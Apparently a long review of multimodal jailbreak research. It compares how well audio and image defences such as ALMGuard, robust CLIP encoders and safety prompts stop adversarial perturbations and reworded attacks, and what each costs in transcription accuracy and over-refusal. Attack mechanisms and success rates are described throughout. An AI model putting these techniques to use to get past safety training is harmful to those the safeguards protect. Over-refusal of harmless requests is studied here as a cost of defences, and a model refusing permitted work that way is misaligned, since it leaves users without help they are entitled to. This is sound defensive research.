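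Nikolić and colleagues' method would work for speech. Researchers could train an audio-language model to refuse spoken maths problems, jailbreak it with a perturbation and mark its answers. Playing the perturbed recordings to the original model, which does not refuse these problems, would show how many errors come from the perturbation alone. Asking for transcripts would help separate misheard numbers from bad arithmetic.

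If the original model gets 80% of the questions right, such a test would usually detect a relative loss as large as Haiku 4.5's with about 45 questions per condition. Detecting a relative loss of 7.7% would take about 730 per condition, more than the 455 spoken multiple-choice questions that Peng and colleagues use. Putting the same questions to both models would reduce the number needed.

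## Do images show the same trade-off?

Image attacks show parts of the same trade-off, but no published study seems to test one jailbreak perturbation on both harmful requests and harmless image tasks, as Wang and colleagues did for sound. The closest evidence comes from attacks that force a model to write a fixed sentence, and from visible alterations that make it refuse less often. The data on defences is much better because researchers routinely test them on harmless images.

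### No single test like transcription

A model could correctly describe a photo as an appointment card on a fridge and still misread "Thursday" on the card as "Tuesday", so researchers use several tests. For captions, they often report CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches several written by people. It isn't a percentage, and good models score above 100. For visual question answering, they report the share of short answers that are correct, often on a dataset called VQAv2.

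The image task closest to transcription is TextVQA, a set of questions that require reading text in a photograph. It is a looser test than word error rate, because a model that misreads the time on Anna's appointment card can still correctly answer a question about the day. A model can also read the card correctly and still answer wrongly.

Broader benchmarks combine reading with other skills. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes two, MM-Vet and MME. In MM-Vet, GPT-4 grades open-ended answers that draw on six abilities, including reading and arithmetic. MME has 2,374 yes-or-no questions, and a model would get half of them right by guessing. An overall score on either benchmark could hide a large loss in reading ability.

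A model can also answer some questions about a picture without looking at it. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with this by also testing the model without the image. It then calculates two differences:

utility loss = accuracy with the image − accuracy with the defence

defence drift = accuracy with the defence − accuracy without the image

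If the defence drift is near zero, the defended model does no better than one without access to the image. This control would improve most of the studies below. The audit used only 98 questions, and it treats losses under about 2 percentage points as too small to measure. That threshold is optimistic, since 2 points is only about two answers.

Results for reading text in images also depend on the type of text and distortion. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) applied non-adversarial distortions to images. On structured content, several models lost over 40% of their accuracy under the strongest colour shift. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did better than Gemini-3-Flash on clean images (78.18% against 71.52%) but had a lower worst-case score (0.624 against 0.860).

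### Larger budgets help image attackers

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four steps. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as invisible and changes of 4/255 as noticeable only to someone paying close attention.

They also tested much larger jailbreak perturbations on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. They paired each adversarial image with 40 typed harmful requests. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of the requests with the unperturbed image, and to 24, 28 and 36 at three perturbation budgets, each double the last. For audio, by contrast, Dingeto and colleagues found no clear benefit from a larger budget, though their attack already worked on most requests at the smallest one.

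Another likely reason for the difference is that the harmful request was typed, as in the audio attack by Gupta and colleagues. The model could therefore read the request no matter how badly the perturbation damaged the picture.

Schlarmann and colleagues did not test harmless questions with these jailbreak images, so their experiment measures attack strength but not task utility. Utility matters mainly when an attacker adds a universal perturbation to other people's pictures, and none of these image experiments tests that case.

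*Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports results for attacks that try to make a model write a particular sentence, such as a false warning about the stock market, whatever the image shows. It measures how often the attacks worked and how well the model's output described the same perturbed images. The table compares LLaVA's standard image encoder, CLIP, with three encoders trained to resist perturbations. Each result under attack covers 60 attempts and lists the caption score first, then the attack success rate.

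| Encoder | Caption score, clean images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 121.7 | 0.7 / 100% | 0.7 / 100% | 0.7 / 100% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 65.2 / 0% | 54.5 / 0% | 21.9 / 26.7% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 80.4 / 0% | 57.9 / 1.7% | 8.0 / 65.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA | 108.6 | 107.8 / 0% | 94.5 / 0% | 37.0 / 3.3% |

The clean scores come from a larger set of images, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little. The larger differences show that a failed attack can still make captions worse. At 4/255, no attack on the FARE encoder worked, but the caption score was about a quarter lower than on clean images. At 16/255, 35% of the attacks on it failed, and the captions in those cases had a calculated average score of only about 22.

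In this experiment, attack success and damage grow together, which they mostly don't in the audio results. Part of this apparent trade-off is automatic, because each success replaces the caption with the attacker's sentence and so lowers the caption score. Jailbreaks don't have this built-in conflict.

### Refusal can fall before understanding does

Visible alterations provide better evidence about how a model's understanding of a request limits jailbreaks. In *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) altered images from harmful requests to increasing degrees, testing three kinds of alteration on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Doubao-1.6. The attacks typically worked best at a moderate degree of change. The models refused more often when the changes were weaker, and stronger changes made the request harder to understand.

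They express this as a product of three probabilities:

A(s) = I(s) × [1 − r(s)] × q(s)

Here s is the degree of alteration and A is the attack success rate. I is the probability that the model still recognises the harmful intent, and r is the probability that it refuses if it recognises that intent. If it recognises the intent and doesn't refuse, q is the probability that it gives the harmful answer instead of something vague or irrelevant. As s increases, A rises as long as the proportional gain in 1 − r is larger than the combined proportional losses in I and q, and it peaks when the two are equal.

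To test the account, Zhou and colleagues measured refusal and understanding separately. These are their results for GPT-5:

| Alteration | Refusal rate | Similarity to the request's key phrases | Request correctly judged harmful | Average severity of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.74% | 0.189 | 5.61% | 1.45 |
| Mildest | 91.10% | 0.239 | 21.64% | 2.24 |
| Second | 90.36% | 0.237 | 17.44% | 2.06 |
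| Third | 86.00% | 0.219 | 16.76% | 1.92 |
| Strongest | 85.23% | 0.193 | 15.54% | 1.73 |

Between the mildest and strongest alterations, the share of requests that GPT-5 did not refuse rose from 8.9% to 14.8%, but its responses became less severe. If the success rate also fell, the product of I and q must have fallen by roughly 40% or more to offset this rise. Measured similarity fell by only 19%, which suggests that many of the extra responses were vague or irrelevant.

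But the measures of understanding are weak. Every request was harmful, so even random guessing would have judged about half of them correctly. GPT-5 also scored four times as high on altered images as on unaltered ones, which is unlikely to reflect understanding alone. It may have declined to judge many of the unaltered images, and if so, the test partly measures willingness to answer. On GPT-4o-mini, where this problem seems smaller, refusals fell from 84% to 74% under the mildest alteration, while the similarity score stayed at about 0.243. Under stronger alterations, refusals and similarity both fell.

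Zhou and colleagues' test of 168 requests on several versions of LLaVA also supports the explanation. A version with extra safety training produced no harmful answers to unaltered images, and moderate alteration raised the attack's success. The standard versions often complied even when the images were unaltered, and alteration mostly made the attack weaker. Success therefore peaks at moderate alteration only if the model tends to refuse when the images are unaltered.

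The pattern resembles the rise and fall in GRM's success on audio, which Wang and colleagues attributed to semantic drift. The image study tests that kind of explanation more directly, but its alterations were visible and it didn't measure performance on harmless images.

### What robust encoders cost

A defender can train the image encoder to produce nearly the same output for clean and perturbed images. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with a method called FARE. For each training image x, they searched within the budget ε for the perturbed version z that most disturbed the encoder, then adjusted the encoder to reduce

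max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. This resembles GRM's drift penalty, except that the defender adjusts the model instead of the perturbation. An older method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to label perturbed images correctly.

The next table shows accuracy with the LLaVA-1.5 model. The attacks in the last two columns tried to cause wrong answers, not jailbreaks.

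| Encoder and training budget | VQAv2, clean | TextVQA, clean | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 | TextVQA, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 74.5% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7% | 31.9% | 23.0% | 9.1% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3% | 27.6% | 30.5% | 10.9% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2% | 20.7% | 31.7% | 9.3% |

Accuracy falls most on questions that require reading text in an image. With the larger training budget, FARE lost 8% of its original accuracy on the general questions in VQAv2 but 26% on TextVQA. A plausible reason is that this training teaches the encoder to ignore fine detail, which it needs to recognize small letters. A company that tested only general questions would underestimate how much accuracy an assistant would lose when reading appointment cards.

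In the jailbreak test with 40 requests, LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 gave 13 harmful answers without a perturbation. At the three perturbation budgets, it gave 15, 16 and 23, compared with 24, 28 and 36 with standard CLIP. So the encoder removed much of the perturbation's effect but didn't make LLaVA refuse more of the requests it already answered without one. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

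The drop in performance on clean images doesn't determine how much protection a defender gets. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA with two large encoders, G and H, that had already been trained on web-scale data to resist perturbations. They also tested FARE and a similar method, Sim-CLIP. For the jailbreak test, they paired a perturbed image with 1,200 prompts designed to produce toxic text.

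| Encoder | TextVQA, clean | Caption score, clean | Toxic responses out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 44.1% | 126.5 | 503 |
| FARE | 33.4% | 117.3 | 299 |
| Sim-CLIP | 24.9% | 106.8 | 422 |
| Robust-LLaVA, H | 25.1% | 108.4 | 272 |
| Robust-LLaVA, G | 24.3% | 110.4 | 137 |

The last three encoders had similarly poor reading accuracy, but the number of toxic responses ranged from 137 to 422. A defender can evidently lose that much reading accuracy and gain little protection. The ranking also depends on the attack. H did slightly better than G against an attack that puts harmful text into images, which succeeded 45% of the time against H, 48% against G and 62% against standard CLIP.

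Malik and colleagues describe their encoders' clean performance as comparable to that of other robust encoders. That is fair for captions, but TextVQA accuracy was 45% lower with G than with standard CLIP. Using both encoders together restored accuracy to 46.2% but also let attackers exploit the weaker encoder. Under perturbations of 4/255, the caption score was 93.2 with G alone and 18.1 with both.

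Tests on clean photographs also miss part of the loss in utility. When Malik and colleagues went from the mildest to the most severe contrast reduction, the caption score fell by 96% with G and 31% with standard CLIP. With fog, it fell by 57% and 14%. G was more robust than CLIP to noise and image compression, which are closer to the small pixel changes G was trained on.

Much longer training seems to avoid most of the loss. *Double Visual Defense* trained an encoder on perturbed images from the start. LLaVA with this encoder scored 75.9% on VQAv2 and 45.1% on TextVQA, compared with 76.6% and 46.1% with standard CLIP. Further training of the whole model against perturbations of up to 8/255 made it more accurate under strong attacks but lowered these scores to 69.4% and 38.9%, so a trade-off remains.

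This comparison favors the new encoder in two ways. First, the new encoder is larger than the standard one and was trained on different data, so an ordinary encoder of the same size trained on the same data might have scored higher. Second, the older robust encoders received smaller images. FARE's TextVQA accuracy was 19 points below standard CLIP's, but standard CLIP itself lost about 9 points at the lower resolution.

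FARE also needs far less computation, about 0.2% of that used to train CLIP, whereas the new encoder trained on more than 5 billion samples and took about a week on a large cluster. Training a model on perturbed images without first making its encoder robust seems unlikely to work. In *Double Visual Defense*, a model with an ordinary encoder collapsed when trained this way. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also found that such training made an ordinary model worse on both clean and attacked images, but that it helped if the encoder was already robust.

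### Noise, blur and written warnings

Other defences change the model's input instead of the model itself. *UniGuard* (Oh, Jin et al., 2024) computes a protective perturbation for images and combines it with text added to the prompt. The text is either optimised or a fixed sentence telling the model not to include harmful content. The paper measures attack success as the share of responses that an automatic tool rated as abusive, and utility as accuracy on 1,000 questions about images.

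| Defence on LLaVA-1.5 | Attack success rate | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 82.0% |
| Blur | 39.0% | 80.1% |
| Image compression | 37.7% | 78.1% |
| Adding noise, then rebuilding the image with a generative model | 40.4% | 41.2% |
| Protective perturbation with optimised text | 25.2% | 81.8% |
| Protective perturbation with fixed sentence | 25.7% | 77.2% |

The larger loss is more likely to come from the fixed sentence than from the perturbation, which Oh and colleagues suggest may hide important details. The last two defences differ mainly in their text, and the one with optimised text got only two fewer questions right than the undefended model. Similarly, a safety prompt harmed Qwen2-Audio's transcripts more than a protective perturbation did.

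The perturbation was less effective on its own, lowering attack success to 53.7%. Doubling the budget lowered it to 38.8%, about the same as blur, but also began to reduce accuracy on harmless tasks. The defender therefore does face a trade-off here, and Oh and colleagues recommend the smaller budget. They did not test blur with the same added text, so it is unclear whether the optimised perturbation is worth the extra effort.

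How much accuracy a model loses when its input images are randomly changed depends on how strong the changes must be to disrupt an attack. In *Leave My Images Alone* (2026), the owner of a photograph adds a perturbation that makes models refuse to analyse it. Adding enough random noise to cancel the perturbation lowered refusals from over 90% to almost zero, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to about 80%. Malik and colleagues (2026) report that strong random transformations protected ordinary models with little loss of performance on clean images. Their attacker knew the model's weights but not that the defender would transform the image. An attacker who knew this could optimise a perturbation to survive the transformation.

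Some newer defences adjust the model's internal values while it processes an image or video. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports that its method cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 from 29.3% to 3.2% in a test with harmful video queries. It also reports almost unchanged scores on MME, including its reading questions. That is encouraging, but MME's yes-or-no questions are an easy test of reading, because a model can confirm that a card says "Thursday" without being able to transcribe it.

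Zhou and colleagues found that adding noise to an image or compressing it could turn a refusal by GPT-4.1 into a harmful answer when the original image had no adversarial perturbation. A defender who blurs or compresses every image should therefore test ordinary harmful requests as well as optimised attacks, since a change that stops an optimised attack could help an ordinary harmful request succeed.

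## How can a protective perturbation be kept from harming ordinary use?

Confining a protective perturbation to a few Mel bands prevents most of the damage to transcription, as Jin and colleagues showed with their ALMGuard defence. On Qwen2-Audio, the restricted perturbation blocked jailbreaks almost as well as one covering the whole spectrum, and the word error rate was 8.70% instead of 26.85%. However, the restriction may do little to prevent over-refusal, and ALMGuard failed to reduce unsafe answers when a rival group tested it on other jailbreaks.

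### The problem ALMGuard is meant to solve

Jin and colleagues suppose that safety-trained models have "safety shortcuts", patterns in the sound that make a model more likely to refuse whatever the speaker says. To find such a pattern, they look for the perturbation δ that minimises

E[ L_safe( f(M(a(x)) + δ) ) ]

Here x is a harmful spoken request, a is a jailbreak applied to it, M computes the spectrogram and f is the model. L_safe is low when the model is likely to answer with a stock refusal. The perturbation must also stay within the budget ε and change the model's output on harmless recordings by at most τ on average.

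The objective includes the jailbreak, so the perturbation is optimised to work on recordings an attacker has already altered. The researchers trained it on 50 AdvBench requests with three jailbreaks applied to them. They used the same refusal as the target every time, hoping this would help the perturbation work on new requests.

The protective perturbation δ is added to the spectrogram because perturbing the waveform did more harm to ordinary performance under the same optimisation settings. A vendor can easily modify the spectrogram, since it controls the software between the microphone and the encoder.

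The constraint on harmless recordings is harder to enforce. Jin and colleagues first tried the term based on Whisper's transcripts, but it did little to preserve utility on the full spectrum. The table also shows their results on Qwen2-Audio with a restriction to 16 bands. The attack, AdvWave-P, adds an optimised perturbation to the harmful recording.

| Bands perturbed by the defence | Transcription term | WER | Attack success rate |
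|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 6.85% | 80.8% |
| All 128 | no | 26.85% | 12.7% |
| All 128 | yes | 24.73% | 10.8% |
| 16 chosen | no | 7.61% | 12.5% |
| 16 chosen | yes | 7.68% | 11.0% |

The restriction removed 96% of the added word errors without weakening the defence against this attack. Adding the transcription term to the restriction removed none of the remaining errors. Attack success was slightly lower with the term in both cases, but the researchers attribute the small differences on 16 bands to random variation, which is reasonable because every result comes from a single run.

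This test used one particular penalty. Penalizing changes in the model's own answers to harmless requests would be closer to the original constraint, but Jin and colleagues don't report trying that.

### Choosing the bands

Instead, they ask which bands have a large influence on refusal and a small influence on transcription. For each band, they measure how steeply L_safe changes when the values in that band change, ignoring the sign and averaging over time. They do the same for Whisper's transcription loss. The score of band f is

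s_f = (influence on refusal) / (influence on transcription + c)

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The defence keeps the k bands with the highest scores.

Suppose a spectrogram had only four bands, with these invented values, and c were negligible:

| Band | Influence on refusal | Influence on transcription | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 |
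| C | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 |

With k = 2, the defence would perturb bands C and D. If influences add up, these two bands have 20% of the total influence on refusal and 4% of the total influence on transcription. Band A has the most influence on refusal, but the rule excludes it because changing it would garble speech.

The example also shows that the score can favor a band that barely affects refusal. Band D ranks first because it affects transcription even less. Choosing B and C would give 52% of the influence on refusal for 20% of the influence on transcription, which may be a better trade-off. Ranking by this ratio makes sense when the limit is on total harm to transcription, but ALMGuard limits the number of bands, so a nearly useless band can take the place of a useful one. A larger c would help, since c = 0.5 lowers D's score to about 0.7 and the rule then selects B and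 C.

This could matter in practice, because Jin and colleagues report that most real bands have little influence on either objective. The gradients also measure the effects of very small changes, so a band's influence may differ once the perturbation is large enough to affect refusals.

After choosing the bands, the researchers fill them with random noise and repeatedly adjust it to make refusals more likely. At each step they cut back any value that exceeds the budget and reset the other bands to zero. They no longer enforce the constraint on harmless recordings, so a vendor using this method can't set τ in advance and must measure the damage afterwards.

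The chosen bands were similar across the four models tested, which the researchers take as a sign that the models share safety shortcuts. Some of the similarity is built into the score, though, because its measure of influence on transcription comes from Whisper whichever model is being defended.

### What the restriction saves

The main test on Qwen2-Audio compares 48 chosen frequency bands with the full spectrum. AdvWave adds optimised noise to the end of a recording. PAIR-Audio uses spoken requests that another language model has reworded to get past refusals.

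| Measure | No defence | All 128 bands | 48 chosen bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave success | 86.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| AdvWave-P success | 80.8% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| PAIR-Audio success | 45.0% | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| Average attack success | 70.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| WER | 6.85% | 26.85% | 8.70% |
| Response quality score | 6.25 | 5.08 | 5.69 |

The restricted perturbation reduces average attack success 96% as much as the full-spectrum version does and adds 91% fewer word errors. The small loss of protection comes entirely from PAIR-Audio, the attack that relies on wording.

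Answer quality recovers less well, regaining only about half of the lost points under the restriction. The remaining drop is 0.56, or 9% of the original score. Jin and colleagues call this negligible, which seems generous for a drop that would affect every customer. Answer quality may recover less because the band score protects only transcription. Answering a question about a speaker's mood may depend on parts of the sound that a recogniser doesn't need to identify the words.

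On Lyra-Base, the 48-band defence lowered WER from 9.03% to 7.87% and raised the quality score from 2.81 to 2.96. The objective does not reward better transcription, so these gains may be chance or a quirk of a weak model. On LLaMA-Omni, the quality score fell from 4.95 to 4.68.

Jin and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random set of bands, so the ablation doesn't show whether the score picks good bands or whether any 48 would work as well. In Wang and colleagues' attack, which uses a similar restriction, random bands preserved transcription almost as well as chosen ones.

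A later experiment is related to this question but doesn't answer it. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used ALMGuard's released choice of bands to remove about a tenth of the energy of AdvWave-P's perturbation, rather than to add a protective one. The attack then succeeded on 15% of 520 requests, compared with an average of 17% (range 15.0% to 18.7%) for 20 random selections matched for energy and bandwidth. Chen and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive and say that it doesn't evaluate the defence itself.

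Their result does show that AdvWave-P is fragile. The attack normally succeeds about three quarters of the time, but it mostly fails when any of these selections removes a tenth of its energy. A defence can therefore do well against it just by disturbing it, without activating a safety shortcut.

### How many bands to perturb

Jin and colleagues chose 48 bands after testing 0, 16, 48, 96 and 128 on Qwen2-Audio. As the number of bands grew, PAIR-Audio attacks succeeded less often, but the word error rate (WER) rose.

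The increase in WER per percentage point of protection is about 13 times as large beyond 48 bands as below it. Going from none to 48 bands lowers PAIR-Audio's success by 10.1 percentage points and raises WER by 1.85. Going from 48 to 128 lowers its success by another 7.4 points and raises WER by 18.15.

AdvWave-P succeeds 12.5%, 11.7% and 12.7% of the time against 16, 48 and 128 bands, so there is hardly any trade-off for this attack. A vendor worried only about attacks of this kind could use 16 bands and accept less than one extra word error per hundred words. More bands mainly help against persuasive or disguised wording, where the defence is weakest.

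A narrow perturbation didn't protect Qwen2.5-Omni against attacks such as PAIR-Audio, so the researchers perturbed all 128 bands. This lowered the quality score from 7.26 to 6.02, a larger drop than on Qwen2-Audio with the same coverage, but reduced PAIR-Audio's success rate only from 60.4% to 51.2%. Local smoothing, a simple filter that averages neighbouring samples of the recording, lowered the attack's success rate to 46.2% and left quality at 7.23.

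The paper gives no WER for Qwen2.5-Omni under the defence, which is a serious omission because full-spectrum coverage nearly quadrupled Qwen2-Audio's WER. Wang and colleagues' jailbreak also needed the full spectrum on Qwen2.5-Omni, so narrow perturbations seem to work poorly on this model whether they encourage compliance or refusal.

### The 4.6% and the 14.6%

Jin and colleagues report in their abstract that ALMGuard reduces the success rate of advanced attacks on audio-language models to 4.6%, averaged over four models. That figure is for one attack, AdvWave; the average over all six attacks in the paper is 14.6%.

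| Attack | Used in training the defence? | Success without defence | Success with ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave | yes | 53.5% | 4.6% |
| AdvWave-P | yes | 68.5% | 7.8% |
| Optimised sound before the request (Gupta and colleagues) | no | 29.3% | 1.9% |
| PAIR-Audio | yes | 39.1% | 26.3% |
| Persuasive wording (PAP-Audio) | no | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt (ICA) | no | 18.3% | 10.9% |
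| Average | | 41.6% | 14.6% |

The headline result is fair for attacks that optimise the sound. With the defence, the first three rows average 4.8%, down from 50.4%, and one of those attacks was not used in training. But the three attacks that rely on wording or examples fall only from 32.9% to 24.4%.

Even that reduction comes mostly from LLaMA-Omni. On the other three models, the average for these attacks falls from 32.1% to 27.9%. On Qwen2-Audio, PAP-Audio's success drops from 47.6% to 46.2%, or two fewer successes out of 145 requests. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and explain that their perturbation doesn't target the meaning of a request.

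Comparing ALMGuard with random noise helps show whether its protection depends on optimising the perturbation. On Qwen2-Audio, noise cut AdvWave's success rate from 86.4% to 3.7%, nearly matching ALMGuard's 3.1%, so any disturbance may be enough to stop the attack. On LLaMA-Omni, noise left AdvWave's success rate at 54.8%, while ALMGuard reduced it to 2.9%, so the optimised perturbation had an effect beyond that of noise.

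### A guarantee that doesn't reach new attacks

Jin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the defence to work on attacks it hasn't met. They rescale L_safe so that it lies between 0 and 1, and show that with probability at least 1 − α,

average loss in real use ≤ average loss in training + √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

where n is the number of training recordings.

The result assumes that the training recordings are independent samples of the jailbreaks that will be used against the model in practice. Recordings made by applying three attacks to the same 50 requests are not independent, and they can't represent an attack nobody has invented yet. The formula also assumes that the perturbation was fixed before anyone looked at the training data, but the researchers optimised theirs on that data.

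The guarantee would be weak even if the assumptions held. With n = 150 and α = 5%, the added term is 0.11. The rescaling divides the average loss per token by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, 0.11 is about 1.3 units of unscaled loss per token. A ten-token refusal could then be about half a million times less likely than in training, and the guarantee would still hold. The measured results on unseen attacks are much better evidence than the theorem.

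### Attackers who know about the defence

All the results so far come from attackers who ignore the defence. Jin and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of it, who could optimise AdvWave's noise with the protective perturbation in place. The attack's success rate on LLaMA-Omni was then only 11.9% lower than against the undefended model. If this means percentage points, as similar figures elsewhere in the paper do, the attack succeeded about 66% of the time, compared with 2.9% for an attacker who doesn't adapt.

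The researchers describe this as strong resistance, and it was the best result among the six defences they tested, since the other five left attack success above 70%. For a vendor, though, a defence fails if the attack still works two times out of three. The vendor might keep the perturbation secret, but not if it releases the model and the defence for anyone to download. The test covers one attack on one model, so the loss of protection may be larger or smaller with other attacks or models.

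### A retest on other jailbreaks

Liao and colleagues later tested ALMGuard on Qwen2-Audio alongside AEGIS, their own defence. They used jailbreaks from three other benchmarks to measure the unsafe rate, the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe. To measure over-refusal, they used a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Test | No defence | ALMGuard |
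|---|---|---|
| AJailBench, unsafe rate | 12.55% | 13.09% |
| JALMBench, two subsets, unsafe rate | 16.70% | 22.73% |
| SACRED-Bench, unsafe rate | 42.45% | 43.55% |
| XSTest, harmless questions refused | 36.8% | 48.8% |

ALMGuard didn't reduce the unsafe rate on any of the three benchmarks. The small rises on AJailBench and SACRED-Bench could easily be due to chance. The rise on JALMBench, the benchmark from Peng and colleagues, is too large to be chance if the test included all 946 items in the two subsets. But four other defences in the same comparison also had higher unsafe rates on JALMBench than no defence, and three of them, including a written safety instruction, did worse than ALMGuard. The test itself may therefore be part of the cause, and it would be premature to conclude that ALMGuard makes models less safe.

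The result contradicts the original paper less than it first appears to. Liao and colleagues say their benchmarks cover disguised wording, requests in several languages, requests hidden in conversations between several speakers, and changes to the audio signal. They don't report separate results for signal changes, and the sets they chose don't include AdvWave. ALMGuard had already done almost nothing on Qwen2-Audio against PAP-Audio, the wording attack that wasn't used in its training. The retest mostly extends that failure to more jailbreaks of the same general kind.

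The defence in the retest also differed slightly from the original, because Liao and colleagues retrained it on the data they used for AEGIS. That data contains jailbreaks closer to the ones in the test, so retraining should in principle have helped, but it may also have produced a badly tuned perturbation. They don't report how many bands they perturbed, or whether the retrained version still stopped AdvWave.

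It evidently had some effect, since the model refused many more harmless questions. But SARSteer, another competitor, also did much worse in the retest than in its own paper. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) claim in *SARSteer* that it preserves responses to harmless requests, but in the retest it raised over-refusal by 41.6 percentage points. Either the original papers used easier tests or the retrained versions were poor, and the published results don't show which.

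Both teams had an interest in the results. A weak ALMGuard makes Liao and colleagues' AEGIS look better, and Jin and colleagues chose the attacks and benchmarks for their own paper. Differences between judges matter less here, because the same judge scored Qwen2-Audio with and without the defence. A judge's false alarms could still hide some improvement on AJailBench, where only about one in eight responses counted as unsafe before the defence was added.

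Most likely, ALMGuard works against attacks that optimise the sound without accounting for the defence, but does little against disguised wording. Testing both the released and the retrained perturbation on both papers' jailbreaks would show how much of the difference between their results comes from the retraining. The two groups already have the data and code needed for this test.

### Harmless requests close to the line

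The 12-point rise in over-refusal matters more for ordinary use than the small rise in WER. Qwen2-Audio answered 63.2% of the XSTest questions without a defence and 51.2% with ALMGuard, so the defence reduced the number of borderline questions it answered by about a fifth.

The original tests could easily have missed this. Jin and colleagues measured ordinary performance on audiobook sentences and AIR-Bench-Chat questions, few of which a model would classify as dangerous. Lin and colleagues show that such tests can mislead. They rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar words, such as asking how to get an official bank statement instead of a fake one. They then gave Qwen2-Audio two kinds of written safety instruction.

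| Safety instruction | Refused, AIR-Bench | Average grade, AIR-Bench | Refused, harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23% | 7.43 | 21.6% |
| AdaShield | 2.78% | 7.39 | 36.0% |
| FSD | 2.64% | 7.31 | 63.6% |

On AIR-Bench, the two instructions barely lower the model's scores, and by similar amounts, but one of them makes the model refuse nearly two thirds of the rewritten requests. Although these are instructions rather than perturbations, they show that a defence can leave general audio questions nearly unaffected and still block many legitimate requests.

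A simple explanation could account for why ALMGuard raised over-refusal without stopping the new jailbreaks. Suppose each request has a refusal score, the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold, and the protective perturbation raises every score by a fixed amount. The message to Anna starts far below the threshold and stays below it. A question about bank statements starts just below the threshold and crosses it, so the model refuses. A well-disguised harmful request may start as far below as the message to Anna, so the model still answers it. Real models are more complicated, and nobody has tested this explanation on ALMGuard.

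If it is roughly right, choosing better bands can reduce garbled speech but can't remove this harm, because the defence is meant to push the model towards refusal. A vendor could add borderline harmless requests to the training set and penalise any change in the model's answers to them. The optimiser might then find a perturbation that affects harmful requests more than harmless ones, or only a weaker defence. The alternative is to intervene only when a request looks risky, as AEGIS does.

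## What do other defences cost legitimate users?

Several defences that barely affect general audio tasks make a model refuse many more harmless requests. In a comparison of ten open models, a safety prompt raised the share of harmless requests refused from 17% to 46%. The message to Anna would still get through most of these defences, but a user who asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop might be refused.

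A vendor can filter the audio, add instructions, screen requests or answers, replace the audio with a transcript, retrain the model, or change its internal values while it runs. The best evidence suggests that defences harm legitimate users less when they act only on requests that look risky.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Liao and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones. They had a synthetic voice read the questions aloud, then searched each response for stock refusal phrases. Their rates for undefended models are all multiples of 0.4%, which is consistent with using the 250 harmless questions in the original XSTest. If so, one percentage point is two or three questions.

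Searching for refusal phrases is quick, but it misses responses that avoid the question without an apology. It also counts responses as refusals when they include an apology but then provide help.

The refusal rate depends even more on the choice of questions. Without any defence, Qwen2-Audio refuses about 1% of general audio questions, 22% of the harmless rewrites from Lin and colleagues, and 37% of the spoken XSTest questions.

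A five-point rise on XSTest therefore mainly affects people who regularly ask questions that resemble harmful requests, such as nurses asking about overdoses or novelists asking about poisons. Most customers rarely ask such questions, so the rise doesn't mean that five more in every hundred will be refused.

### Filtering the sound

The simplest defences are meant to disrupt an adversarial perturbation before it reaches the model. In an early study of audio jailbreaks, *SpeechGuard* (2024), Peri and colleagues added random noise to mask the perturbation. Smoothing and downsampling, which discards the highest frequencies, serve the same purpose.

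Adding noise works against some attacks but not others. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it stopped nearly all AdvWave attacks on Qwen2-Audio. It barely weakened Wang and colleagues' GRM attack, whose success rate fell from 92.31% to 91.35%, or one fewer success out of 104 requests. This is probably because GRM's perturbation has to work on hundreds of different recordings, so it can't rely on fine details that a little noise would destroy. Smoothing was more effective against GRM, but the attack still succeeded 56.73% of the time.

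Filters can have little effect on legitimate users. Smoothing, for example, hardly affected the quality of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers. But a filter strong enough to stop GRM might also remove parts of the speech, and a milder filter that stops only fragile attacks gives a vendor little protection.

As with images, filtering could help some attackers. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* tested an attack that makes 20 versions of a harmful recording with ordinary edits, including added noise, frequency filters and resampling. Across ten models, 7.1% of plain harmful requests succeeded, compared with 22.3% when a request counted as successful if any of its 20 versions worked. A vendor would apply one fixed filter, so the effect should be much smaller, but it is worth testing for.

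### Safety prompts and input guards

The same study compared two defences that do not alter the audio, a safety prompt and an input guard called VoiceShield. The guard is a separate classifier that checks each recording and blocks those it labels malicious. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and averaged the results over the models.

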